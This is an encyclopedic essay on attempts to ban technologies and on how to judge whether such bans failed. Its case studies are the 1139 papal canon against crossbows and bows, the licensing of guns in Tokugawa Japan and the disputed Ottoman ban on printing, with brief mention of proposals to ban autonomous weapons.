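# Attempts to ban transformative technologies, from the crossbow to AI, and why many fail

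## What counts as a ban, and how to tell whether it failed

A technology ban is an official rule that forbids a technology, or some use of it, across a religion, a state or a group of states. Authorities have issued such rules for at least nine hundred years, against technologies including crossbows, poison gas, landmines and human cloning. Their reasons have ranged from horror at a weapon to the worries of an established industry. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the years from 1886 to 1949, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes this largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. Some of the newest proposals concern artificial intelligence. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reported that Pope Leo XIV had urged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, which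 select and attack targets without human control.

People who doubt that bans work often cite the crossbow. A medieval pope banned it and armies used it anyway, so they argue that banning a useful technology is futile. Erath (2024), in *From Crossbows to Nuclear Weapons*, tells the story this way and extends it to landmines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons. Crossbow bolts could pierce armour, so people defending castles had good reason to keep crossbows, and the ban did nothing to protect them from attack. Erath, who works for an arms control organisation, objects to bans that leave the underlying insecurity in place. Others conclude more broadly that bans are futile. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* lists the claim that such weapons are coming with or without a ban as one of two common arguments against prohibiting them, and disputes it.

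### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. On this view, research priorities affect which capabilities come early, but the neglected ones are eventually developed too. Sometimes a different technology provides the same capability. Otherwise, general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. This second possibility is the more troubling one for bans, because a rule that can stop a national programme with thousands of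 staff may not stop three people with ordinary equipment forty years later.

Sandberg gives the examples of Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before helicopters existed, and Charles Babbage, who was planning mechanical calculating engines in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of one of Babbage's engines by 1991, although workshops in his day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. Such examples are weak support because they leave out all the old ideas that nobody has realised.

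The condition that development does not cease refers to research as a whole, so it still holds when one technology is banned and work in neighbouring fields carries on. If the conjecture is true, no ban can keep an important capability out of reach forever unless science and engineering stop almost everywhere. But Bostrom did not insist that it is strictly true, and described two ways it could be false. Some capability might be so hard to achieve that even indefinite effort would fall short. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. A permanently successful ban would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that permanent bans are impossible is assuming the point in dispute.

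The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices. A ban on one device could hold forever while people gained the same power from a substitute, which is another technology that gives users most of what the banned one did.

Even if the conjecture is entirely true, it does not specify when a technology will arrive, so a ban that held for three centuries would be compatible with it. It also does not specify the order in which technologies arrive, which can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. Nor does the conjecture specify who will have a technology. Humanity obtained nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine countries have them today, but the conjecture would be just as true if ninety did. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability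 does not imply that anybody will use it.

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written*, a post by a company that wants to automate the entire economy, makes the stronger claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever choices people make now, so they can only hasten the process or wait for others to do it. Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies that this total determinism is wrong and that people can steer the order of development. If Mechanize is right, a ban changes little except who develops a technology first. Bostrom's weaker version leaves open most of what a ban might achieve, since he allowed that in a re-run of history the Industrial Revolution might have happened elsewhere, at another time, or not at all.

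### Kinds of ban

Bans act at different stages in the life of a technology. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort weapons agreements by stage, and with a little widening their scheme covers civilian technologies too:

- A research ban forbids the work that would create or improve a technology. A partial example is the Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996, by which the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Privately funded work continued, and some American states stepped in with money of their own.
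- A possession ban forbids making, stockpiling or owning a technology. The treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions are of this kind, and forbid use as well.
- Non-proliferation means stopping a technology from spreading to new holders while existing holders keep it, as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A common tool is export control, a state's rule against sending goods, people or knowledge abroad without permission.
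- A use ban forbids using a technology but lets people make and own it. Under a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, many states forswear expanding bullets in war, while police forces and private owners regularly fire them.

There are also agreements that only cap numbers, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited fleets of large warships.

What counts as a breach depends on the stage the ban covers. Under a ban on use, a state can legally keep a warehouse full of weapons, even though it could use them within a day. A ban on possession prohibits the stockpile too, but someone has to verify what the state is storing.

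A moratorium is a ban meant to be temporary, usually lasting until stated conditions are met. An example is the pause that biologists called in 1974 on some genetic engineering experiments. A moratorium that ends because its conditions have been met has succeeded, even if it was short.

Technologies are often delayed or abandoned without a ban. Scharre and Lamberth mention the American and Soviet decisions not to pursue anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which no formal agreement required. They also describe a German First World War bayonet with a saw edge for cutting wood, which reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it unilaterally after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers caught carrying one. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collects many more cases, including nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the thirty-odd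 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. He also includes mechanised sawmills in England, which nobody pursued for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Finally, some bans cover technologies that hardly anybody wanted. Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg attributes the success of these rules to very low demand. Weather weapons are harder to classify. The United States tried cloud seeding during the Vietnam War, and a 1977 convention prohibited hostile environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes. Sandberg also counts the convention among the more successful bans, but notes that the technology was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather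 modification remains unrealised. The convention may therefore have had little to restrain.

### Four tests of success

A ban can succeed in at least four senses: the technology never appears, it appears later than it would have, people use it less, or it does less harm. The crossbow argument usually relies on something close to the strictest sense, counting any use at all as failure. Kevin Kelly's *The Futility of Prohibition*, in The Technium, concludes that bans are in effect postponements, which means that they fail in the first sense but succeed in the second.

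Scharre and Lamberth use a looser standard for weapons. They call arms control successful when it restrains states' development, deployment or use of a weapon, or the quantity they hold. They treat success as a spectrum because few agreements have had no violations. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a treaty can hardly count as a success if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show whether a ban meets any of the four tests.

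A made-up case shows how much verdicts on a ban can differ. Suppose forty states agree to ban a new weapon that permanently deafens everyone within half a kilometre. Without the ban, armies would have had it by year 5 and used it in ten wars by year 30, deafening 2,000 people in each. With the ban, a state outside the treaty builds it in year 15, and armies use it in four wars by year 30. These armies are the ones least concerned about civilians, and they deafen 6,000 people per war.

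| Test | Without the ban | With the ban | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology never appears | Appears | Appears | Failure |
| It arrives later | Year 5 | Year 15 | Success, by ten years |
| People use it less | 10 wars | 4 wars | Success |
| It does less harm | 20,000 deafened | 24,000 deafened | Failure |

The last verdict could easily change. If the toll were 3,000 per war, the total with the ban would be 12,000 and the ban would pass. The tests also overlap. Ten wars in the twenty-five years after year 5 is 0.4 a year, so a weapon that arrived in year 15 would be used in six wars by year 30 if nobody held back. Delay therefore accounts for four of the six wars in which nobody used the weapon, and restraint after its arrival accounts for the other two. The harm test is also incomplete unless it includes the harm from what the armies did instead. If they turned to a substitute that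 killed people, the ban may have made things worse even in wars where everyone obeyed it.

Which test to apply depends largely on the ban's purpose. A ten-year delay may be enough for someone who wants time to build a defence, but it does little for a ruler who wants a device gone because it seems an abomination. The result also depends on when the ban is assessed. Many bans hold for a while and then suffer erosion, a gradual weakening through exceptions, evasion, breach, withdrawal or disuse, so the same ban could pass the test of use in year 14 and fail it in year 40.

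### The counterfactual problem

The "Without the ban" column was easy to fill in for the made-up case, but nobody can observe it for a real ban. The effect of a ban on use is the amount of use there would have been without it, minus the amount there was, and historians have evidence only for the second amount. If armies broke a ban a hundred times but would otherwise have used the weapon three hundred times, the ban prevented two-thirds of the use. The chronicles would still contain a hundred breaches and very little about the two hundred times a commander chose not to use the weapon.

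Erath thinks the crossbow ban failed, but he supposes that some medieval Europeans heeded the pope. They were probably not, he adds, the ones living in castles under threat. Obedience from people who would never have used a crossbow adds nothing to a ban's effect, so it is not enough to show that many people complied, and we need to know whether anyone did who had a reason not to.

People misjudge bans in both directions. Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that people underestimate restraint because they remember dangerous new weapons and spectacular failures of arms control, while machines that were never built get little attention. When a state gives up a promising technology, observers tend to decide afterwards that the technology could never have worked. But states also find it easiest to ban what they do not much want, and such bans get credit for restraint that would have happened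 anyway. Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful weapons bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, though they think it too simple to say that no useful weapon can be banned. One partial remedy is to establish first, on separate evidence, that the technology was useful to the people who gave it up. The more useful it was, the less plausible it is that they gave it up for lack of interest.

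How much a ban can change behaviour depends partly on the technology. A dual-use technology has both harmful and legitimate uses, so a rule broad enough to stop the harmful ones may also stop many legitimate ones. States have sometimes avoided this by banning a narrow application, as when they outlawed exploding bullets without restricting the rest of chemistry. Substitutes usually make a ban easier to keep. Whalers, for example, would have fought a ban on whale oil much harder before petroleum products made the oil unnecessary.

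Whether a ban holds also depends on what the parties know about each other. Reciprocity means keeping a rule because, and for as long as, the other side keeps it. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. Reciprocity requires some form of verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying, but this need not involve inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty had no verification provision, perhaps because the signatories assumed they could see what their rivals were building.

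## The papal ban on crossbows and bows

The crossbow argument relies on a single sentence of church law, canon 29 of the Second Lateran Council. Pope Innocent II held this council in Rome in April 1139, after the death of a rival pope, Anacletus II, had ended an eight-year schism. At least five hundred churchmen attended, according to the introduction in EWTN's *History and Text*, which prints an English translation of the council's thirty canons. Most of the canons concern matters such as the sale of church offices, married priests and the dress of bishops. Unlike the ban in the popular story, canon 29 covers ordinary bows as well as crossbows, and it applies only to their use against Christians.

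### The wording of canon 29

The Danish historian Kurt Villads Jensen, in *Løse skud i bøssen*, gives the Latin text, which falls into five parts:

- *Artem autem illam mortiferam et Deo odibilem*, "that deadly art, hateful to God". The council forbade an art, or way of fighting, which makes the canon a use ban.
- *ballistariorum et sagittariorum*, "of crossbowmen and archers". Translators disagree about the *ballistarii*. H. J. Schroeder, a priest whose 1937 translation appears in Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, took them for slingers, and a summary of the council from the Kolbe Foundation has catapults. The archers are less doubtful, though Jensen thinks the word may mean highly trained longbowmen rather than everyone with a bow.
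- *adversus christianos et catholicos*, "against Christians and Catholics". Muslims and pagans remained permitted targets. Jensen suggests that the council added "Catholics" to exclude people who had supported Anacletus.
- *exerceri de cetero*, "to be practised from now on". Jensen thinks *de cetero* more probably means "moreover" here, and simply introduces one more item on the list.
- *sub anathemate prohibemus*, "we forbid under anathema". Anathema was a solemn form of excommunication, which cut a person off from the church and its sacraments.

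The canon gives no reason for the ban and no procedure for enforcing it, and its only penalty for shooting a Christian with a crossbow is anathema. The council was much more specific about other offences. If someone broke the truce on fighting and ignored three warnings, his bishop had to excommunicate him and write to the neighbouring bishops, who had to uphold the sentence or risk their own positions. Knights who died in tournaments lost their right to a church burial. An arsonist had to pay for the damage as far as he could, swear never to start another fire and spend a year in God's service in Jerusalem or Spain.

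### The earlier canon credited to Urban II

Many accounts hold that Innocent was repeating a ban by Urban II, the pope who launched the First Crusade. Scharre and Lamberth date the original ban to a Lateran synod of 1097. A text of this earlier canon survives, and Jensen quotes it from an 1884 edition. Apart from spelling, it is nearly identical to canon 29 but lacks the words "and Catholics". The church historian Daniel Marek (2023), in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, writes that Urban banned only crossbows and that the council of 1139 added bows. The Latin Jensen quotes contradicts this, since it already names archers.

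It is uncertain whether any council under Urban passed this canon. Jensen, citing information from the historian Ane Bysted, reports that scholars dispute the attribution, and that someone may have credited this and other rules to Urban after 1139 to give them more authority. The introduction to EWTN's translation lists the canons of 1139 that came from Urban's councils, and canon 29 is not among them. If the attribution is false, there was only one ban, and the familiar account of a pope reissuing a rule that everybody had ignored for forty years has no basis.

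Popular accounts often date Urban's ban to 1096. One example is RallyPoint's *On August 30, 1146 European leaders outlawed the crossbow*, whose title adds another date. Urban celebrated Christmas 1096 in Rome and held a synod in the Lateran in January 1097, according to Schaff's *History of the Christian Church*, so the ban is easy to misdate by a year. Some writers also mention a third ban, by Innocent III around 1200, but this too may be a mistake. The chapter on archers in González Téllez's *Titulus XV. De Sagittariis*, part of a commentary on church law printed in 1690, bears the name of Innocent III, and one extra stroke in the numeral would have been enough to change Innocent II to Innocent III.

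### Why the council passed it

In a note to his translation, Schroeder suggested that the canon referred to a kind of tournament in which people shot arrows and other missiles for a wager, and that it had nothing to do with war. The Danish historian Niels Lund reinterpreted this as a fairground game in which someone bets that an archer can't hit him at a certain distance. His odds are tolerable while archers use ordinary bows, but get much worse when crossbows arrive. Lund put this forward at the defence of Jensen's doctoral thesis in 2011 and repeated it in a book review. *Løse skud i bøssen* is Jensen's reply to that review.

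Jensen points out that neither Latin text mentions markets or games. Schroeder had cited a French translation of Urban's canon, but Jensen checked it and found no mention of a contest there either. The medieval theologians who discussed the canon all assumed it concerned war. The council had also dealt with tournaments separately, in canon 14. A rule against a dangerous game would hardly need the words "against Christians", since they would still allow the game with non-Christians as targets.

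A more popular explanation is that the church was protecting knights from commoners. A crossbow allowed somebody with little training to kill a man who had spent years and a great deal of money becoming a knight. Scharre and Lamberth find this more plausible than the idea that contemporaries objected to killing from a distance, because ordinary bows killed from further away and, they write, nobody had objected to those. But canon 29 banned ordinary bows too. Including archers in the ban also weakens the explanation about protecting knights, because shooting a war bow well took long practice.

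The explanation is stronger if it depends on who used the weapons rather than on how easy they were to use. Marek notes that many archers and crossbowmen were mercenaries or other non-nobles who did not fight by knightly rules, and that the church was relying on knights to keep the peace. Knights did despise such people. In *The Age of Chivalry*, Stacey describes how knights spared each other for ransom but felt free to massacre peasants and townsmen who took up arms. But Stacey adds that this was the knights' code, not the church's view. The council of 1139 also banned tournaments, the knights' favourite sport, and did not mention mercenaries, whom the church condemned at another council forty years later.

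The text best supports the explanation that the bishops wanted less killing among Christians. From the tenth century, churchmen in France had promoted the Peace of God to protect clergy, peasants and other unarmed people from attack. In the eleventh century they added the Truce of God, which forbade fighting on certain days. The council of 1139 renewed both. Its truce ran from Wednesday evening to Monday morning every week, and continuously through Advent and Christmas and from just before Lent until a week after Easter.

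A contributor to History Stack Exchange quotes Matthew Strickland's book *War and Chivalry*, which treats canon 29 as an extension of this programme to missile weapons, because they caused so many casualties among Christian warriors. This explains why the canon included ordinary bows and why it didn't cover their use against non-Christians. Marek describes a partial precedent, an English synod of 1076 that imposed a year's penance on a soldier who had killed a man but gave archers a fixed penance of three periods of forty days, presumably because an archer often couldn't know whom he had hit. Marek thinks sympathy for knights was also a motive for the ban, and it may have been.

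### The just-war exception

Even on a strict reading, canon 29 allowed crossbows against Muslims and pagans, and church lawyers generally allowed them against heretics as well. The lawyers disagreed about whether Christians could use crossbows against each other in a just war. Jensen and Marek both rely largely on Frederick Russell's *The Just War in the Middle Ages* (1975) for their accounts of this debate.

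The canon was slow to enter the main collections of church law. Gratian left it out of his *Decretum*, which became the standard textbook soon after the council. The canon became part of general church law in 1234, when Pope Gregory IX issued the Decretals, an official collection compiled by the Spanish jurist Raymond of Penyafort. Raymond placed it in the fifth book, on crimes, under the heading "On archers".

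Several lawyers, including Raymond, held that the ban applied literally, even in a just war. Some others, Jensen reports, thought that it always applied but was impossible to carry out. Most commentators before 1234 were more permissive, reasoning that all means were lawful in a just war. Raymond himself recorded this opinion in a handbook for confessors he wrote in the 1220s. John of Freiburg, a fellow Dominican who annotated the handbook later in the century, stated flatly that the ban applied only to unjust wars.

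Lawyers removed most of the ban's content by exempting just wars. Around 1210 the lawyer Laurentius Hispanus listed five conditions for a just war: laymen had to fight it, to recover property or defend their homeland, out of necessity, without hatred or greed, and on the authority of a lawful ruler. Few kings would have concluded that their own wars failed these conditions. The church already condemned fighting in an unjust war, and its books of penances had come to treat killing in one as murder. The narrower ban therefore forbade crossbows only to people whom the church already forbade to fight.

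Lawyers weakened the penalty too. Marek reports an opinion, credited to the jurist Huguccio, that the anathema applied to an offender only after a judge's sentence. Henry of Susa, a leading thirteenth-century canonist known as Hostiensis, argued that a pope could tolerate especially deadly weapons without guilt, as long as he did not directly order anyone to use them.

It is hard to tell whether these opinions changed anybody's conduct or merely excused it. Rulers were hiring crossbowmen well before John of Freiburg wrote, so at least some of the weakening of the ban probably followed the practice.

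### Crossbows in Christian armies

Marek collects figures for crossbows and crossbowmen, mostly from the work of the French historian Philippe Contamine.

| Date | Who had or wanted them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 | King John of England | 84 mounted crossbowmen |
| Early 13th century | The French royal domain | 278 crossbows |
| 1231 | The Lombard League, an alliance of Italian cities | 1,500 crossbowmen on foot, promised by treaty |
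| 1239 | The pope, from a Provençal count | 10 mounted crossbowmen, with 40 knights |
| 1250 | The garrison of Safed in the Holy Land | 300 crossbowmen |
| 1295 | Philip IV of France | 2,000 crossbows, on order |
| 1314 | The Venetian arsenal | 1,131 crossbows |

Some entries in the table don't show a breach of the ban. It prohibited using the weapons against Christians, so the Venetians could still stock an arsenal and the garrison of Safed could still use them against Muslims. But Philip wanted his 2,000 for a war in Aquitaine against the king of England, a fellow Catholic.

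Gregory IX, who accepted the ten mounted crossbowmen listed in the table for 1239, had issued the Decretals five years earlier. Stacey writes that the papacy went on to hire hundreds of crossbowmen for its wars against the emperor Frederick II. Gregory could perhaps have defended this legally, since he had excommunicated Frederick that year and no doubt considered the war just. If so, he was obeying the ban as lawyers had come to interpret it, and it no longer restrained even the head of the church that had issued it.

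Richard I of England, King John's brother and predecessor, is the best-known user of the crossbow. Marek credits him with spreading it in France from about 1185, and says a crossbow killed him in 1199 at the siege of Châlus-Chabrol. According to an old history quoted on History Stack Exchange, people saw his death as a judgement on his impiety.

The chronicler William the Breton wrote that people in France had seldom used crossbows before Richard. If he was right, crossbows stayed rare there for more than forty years after the council, and the ban might have delayed their spread. But Strickland found that archers and crossbowmen remained an integral part of Anglo-Norman armies, and that crossbows had been killing knights since the eleventh century. Even if crossbows were rare in France, their cost or a shortage of skilled men could explain it equally well. There is no comparable sign that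 anyone gave up ordinary bows, and by the end of Edward I's reign in 1307, archers made up most of the English infantry.

Churchmen eventually became comfortable with both weapons. In late medieval Flanders, crossbowmen formed guilds under the patronage of Saint George and archers under that of Saint Sebastian, and members of religious orders served as the guilds' pastors.

### Did Conrad III obey?

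Some modern accounts name Conrad III, king of Germany from 1138 to 1152, as a ruler who kept the ban. If true, the case would be important because Conrad would have given up a useful weapon while his rivals kept theirs. A contributor to History Stack Exchange looked for evidence and found two modern works. The first is a 1961 article in *The Nation*, "Unilateral Disarmament: 1139 A.D.," in which Jack Rothman wrote that Conrad forbade the crossbow in his armies for thirteen years and tried but failed to persuade other rulers to do the same, and that by 1152 his soldiers were using it again. The second is an encyclopedia of military history, which remarks only briefly that Conrad condemned crossbows in his domains.

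Neither passage, as quoted there, refers to a medieval document. The encyclopedia also claims that Magna Carta banned crossbows in 1215, whereas Marek describes a demand to expel foreign soldiers. Rothman's thirteen years are the time between the council and Conrad's death, so somebody may have inferred the figure from the dates of his reign. The canon also covered archers, so a king who gave up only crossbows would have been obeying half of it.

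In the RallyPoint version, the "Kingdom of Flanders" obeyed too, but Flanders was a county, not a kingdom. The contributor did find that Flemish towns forbade people to shoot bows and crossbows inside their walls, but this was a safety rule, and people could still shoot outside. Unless someone produces a chronicle or a charter, Conrad's obedience should not count as evidence that the ban restrained anybody.

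### How much the failure proves

Historians of medieval warfare agree that commanders ignored canon 29. Strickland thinks they did so because the weapons were effective, and Stacey writes that soldiers disregarded every twelfth-century attempt to ban bows. Jensen is less sure that such rules achieved so little. He compares the council's canons to speed limits, which few drivers obey but which still affect how people drive, and says there might have been even more tournaments without the ban on them. The ban on crossbows could also have limited their use, but there is little evidence that it did. Jensen's closest example is a Danish law of 1241 that required the commander of each ship in the naval levy to carry a crossbow. He has suggested that the levy was therefore meant for crusades against pagans in the Baltic. His suggestion assumes that the Danes respected the ban, so it can't be evidence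 that they did.

The case is also a poor guide to whether a ban can stop a new technology. Marek traces the crossbow to China in the sixth century BC, and Greeks, Celts and Romans used it too. It had returned to European warfare by the early eleventh century, more than a century before the council, and bows go back to the Palaeolithic. The bishops were trying to take away weapons that armies already relied on. Two of the four tests of success, that the technology never appears or that it appears later, hardly apply, and the ban could only have reduced use and harm.

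Finally, the ban relied almost entirely on people's fear for their souls. The council set up no inspections and gave commanders no assurance that their enemies would also give up crossbowmen. A bishop who wanted to act had to confront an armed lord, and the truce canon's call for bishops to lay aside "all timidity" suggests that many were reluctant to do so.

Medieval people could enforce rules of war when they had a stake in them. Stacey describes how, in the later Middle Ages, soldiers sued each other over ransoms and plunder in England's Court of Chivalry and the Parlement of Paris. A soldier whose captain had cheated him of his share had good reason to go to court. Under canon 29, people shot with the banned weapons had the best reason to complain, but the council gave them no way to bring a claim.

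## Guns in Tokugawa Japan and printing in the Ottoman Empire

The crossbow canon is the usual example of a failed ban. Historians now reject much of the two best-known stories about bans that lasted for centuries, one from Japan and one from the Ottoman Empire, though some counts of bans list both as successes. In the Japanese story, the country took up guns in the sixteenth century, gave them up in the seventeenth and went back to the sword until American warships arrived in 1853. In the Ottoman story, sultans forbade printing on pain of death and kept it out of their empire until 1727.

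### Perrin's account of Japan

Guns reached Japan in 1543, when a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), the island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and told a swordsmith to copy them. Japan was in the middle of long civil wars, so demand for guns was high. The warlord Oda Nobunaga relied heavily on them, notably in his victory at Nagashino in 1575, according to Ahmad's book review in Al Hakam. Japanese armies also used guns when they invaded Korea in 1592. The Tokugawa family eventually won the civil wars, and its military government, the shogunate, ruled from 1603 until the 1860s.

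The book Ahmad reviews is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637, and that the country became almost gun-free. From 1607, in his account, the shogunate concentrated gunsmiths in Nagahama and required a state licence for every order. It approved few orders except its own, and it paid the smiths salaries so that they could live without selling guns. The shogunate was the only important customer, and its orders eventually fell to a few hundred guns a year at most. Even in his account, no decree outlawed guns.

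Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, found the story used on both sides of the gun control debate. Supporters of gun control treat Japan as proof that strict rules reduce violence, while David Kopel, a member of the National Rifle Association, thinks the rules worked only because Japan was an isolated dictatorship.

### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians have criticised Perrin's thesis since the 1980s, and Enomoto summarises their findings in English. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, mostly to stop them from carrying swords, which marked their wearers as warriors. Accounts that follow Perrin often begin the disarmament with this order. Its first article does list firearms, along with swords, bows and spears, but the second mentions only swords. Other orders allowed peasants to keep guns for shooting boar, deer and other pests.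 The government apparently forbade people to fire guns in three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, but even there they could own them.

Villagers kept owning guns under the Tokugawa. The local lord surveyed major parts of the Kumamoto domain and counted 1,630 guns in peasant hands in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase of a third in the first years of the supposed abandonment of guns. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the villages there had 586 by 1836. Peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than a thousand guns in 1687, while its warriors had 200.

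These figures also weaken the argument from low production. With maintenance, a matchlock could last for generations, and in 1729 one village paid a gunsmith to repair 35 of them. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any time. Even these may be too low, because they are based on the number of samurai.

The warrior elite also kept guns and displayed them at weddings, funerals, hunting parades and New Year celebrations, as Lauro (2012) showed from Tokugawa family records in *Displaying authority*. This is hard to reconcile with a 2012 book chapter's claim, quoted by Enomoto, that the Japanese dismissed guns as unmanly and dishonourable.

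The shogunate restricted who could make and own guns, but people with permission could legally own and fire them, so this was a licensing system rather than a ban. Shooting at people did become rare. The historian David Howell, whose work Samurai Archives summarises, argues that country people came to think of guns mainly as farm equipment, which they used to scare animals off the crops but hardly ever in quarrels or protests. Perrin's followers are therefore right that there was little gun violence, but a shortage of guns was not the reason.

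### Culture or the absence of enemies

Samurai culture does not easily explain the decline of guns in Japanese warfare, though many writers cite it. They argue that samurai disliked guns because guns allowed a peasant to kill a trained swordsman and took the skill and beauty out of combat. But samurai had much the same culture in 1575, when they were buying guns as fast as smiths could make them because avoiding defeat mattered more to them than any dislike of guns.

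The simpler explanation is that Japan had stopped fighting wars. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–8, the shogunate faced no major war at home or abroad for about two centuries, and Perrin himself listed Japan's safety from invasion among his reasons. A government in that position risks little by not improving its muskets. It also has a reason to limit the supply, since its own subjects are the people most likely to use new guns against it.

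England had a similar restriction but not Japan's long peace. In 1523 Henry VIII's government limited handguns and crossbows to wealthier subjects, partly because it wanted ordinary men to practise with the longbow. Henry was at least as attached to the longbow as the samurai were to their swords. But he went to war with France in 1543, and during the war his government relaxed the restriction so that more men could learn to use guns. One comparison between two very different countries can't settle the matter, but it suggests that rulers set aside their distaste for a weapon once they face a well-armed enemy.

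Events in Japan after 1853 support this. The American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived that year with a squadron of warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within fifteen years the shogunate and its domestic opponents had bought modern Western rifles and were fighting a civil war with them. Villagers had already started to treat their guns as weapons again from the 1840s, because they worried about masterless samurai and other armed wanderers.

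### The decrees of Bayezid II and Selim I

Accounts of the Ottoman ban usually cite two decrees, one by Sultan Bayezid II in 1485 and one by his son Selim I in 1515. No copy of either survives. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) traced the story to early modern Europe. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it from there, and twentieth-century historians later did too. The earliest version Schwartz found is by André Thevet, a French Franciscan, in a 1584 chapter on Gutenberg. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), a blog post with later updates, quotes the passage. Thevet dated Bayezid's decree to 1483, not 1485, and wrote that it forbade Turks to use printed books, on pain of death. Later writers turned this into a ban on printing.

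The dates people give for the ban have since drifted further. Sandberg, who sees little evidence for a comprehensive ban, reports that people cite it as lasting from 1423 to 1727. On those dates, the sultans would have acted some two decades before Gutenberg introduced movable type.

Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the decree Thevet reported. In 1483 Bayezid himself received a printed Italian book with maps as a gift. In 1588 Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, after people had broken into their shipments and taken the goods for little or no payment. Count Marsigli, an Italian who dealt with the Ottomans for twenty years from the 1680s, some of them as a prisoner of war, denied that the Turks were forbidden to print. He wrote that they did not print because they wanted to protect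 the livelihoods of copyists, of whom he counted ninety thousand in Istanbul.

Pearse points out that the missing documents do not prove that the decrees never existed, since it is unclear how many decrees from that period have survived. But he also notes that a sultan's decree lasted only for his own reign. If so, a ban that Selim confirmed in 1515 expired when he died in 1520 unless his successor renewed it, and Thevet mentioned no renewal. Thevet's account, even if completely accurate, is therefore evidence for a ban of 37 years.

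Schwartz argues more broadly that asking why the Ottomans took so long to print assumes that they should have followed Europe, according to the article's abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). On this view, Europeans who already thought the Ottomans inadequate invented the ban as an explanation.

### Presses without permission

Presses had operated in the empire for more than two hundred years before 1727. David and Samuel ben Nahmias, Jewish brothers who had left Spain, printed a law book in Istanbul in 1493. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* estimates that the city's Jewish presses had printed about eight hundred titles by the nineteenth century. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, knows of no document licensing any of these presses and thinks they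 probably did not need a licence.

The authorities did act against particular presses, usually because one Christian group had complained about another. Janissaries, the sultan's infantry, destroyed the Greek press in January 1628 after Jesuits persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press that was printing Catholic propaganda. They left the other Armenian presses alone, on the grounds that Armenians had been printing books since ancient times.

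There may have been a narrower restriction on printing in Arabic script, which was also used for Turkish. Several European travellers reported that the Jewish printers of Istanbul could print in many languages but not in Turkish or Arabic. The best evidence is a 1634 letter, cited by Sabev, from the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman. He wanted to print a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin, and planned to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because "the Turks do not want" Arabic type. Unlike the travellers, he had a practical reason to find out what was allowed. The historian John-Paul Ghobrial suspects that the legend of a general ban grew out of restrictions like this one.

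If the Ottomans restricted printing in Arabic script, the restriction had weakened before 1727. A Christian press in Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic between 1706 and 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents poll tax receipts from the 1690s that were printed in Arabic script from carved blocks. Either the government ordered the receipts or forgers made them, and Istanbul's Jewish or Armenian presses may have printed them.

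### Müteferrika's licence

In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III gave Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, and his partner Said Efendi permission to print. The decree compares printing to striking coins and praises it for producing thousands of accurate copies with little effort. It also cites a legal opinion from the empire's chief religious authority, who approved on condition that educated people check the proofs. It neither mentions nor repeals any earlier ban.

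The decree excluded books on religious law, interpretation of the Quran, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. Müteferrika had not asked to print these, perhaps to avoid a dispute. Restrictions on printing the Quran are much better documented than the decrees of Bayezid and Selim. Nineteenth-century officials confiscated imported copies or sent them back, and a document of 1872 refers to existing rules against printing and selling it. The first officially approved Ottoman edition appeared in 1874. Sabev describes an objection, recorded by the jurist Ahmed Cevdet, that a press would put disrespectful pressure on the sacred text, and the reply that bookbinders had always pressed its pages.

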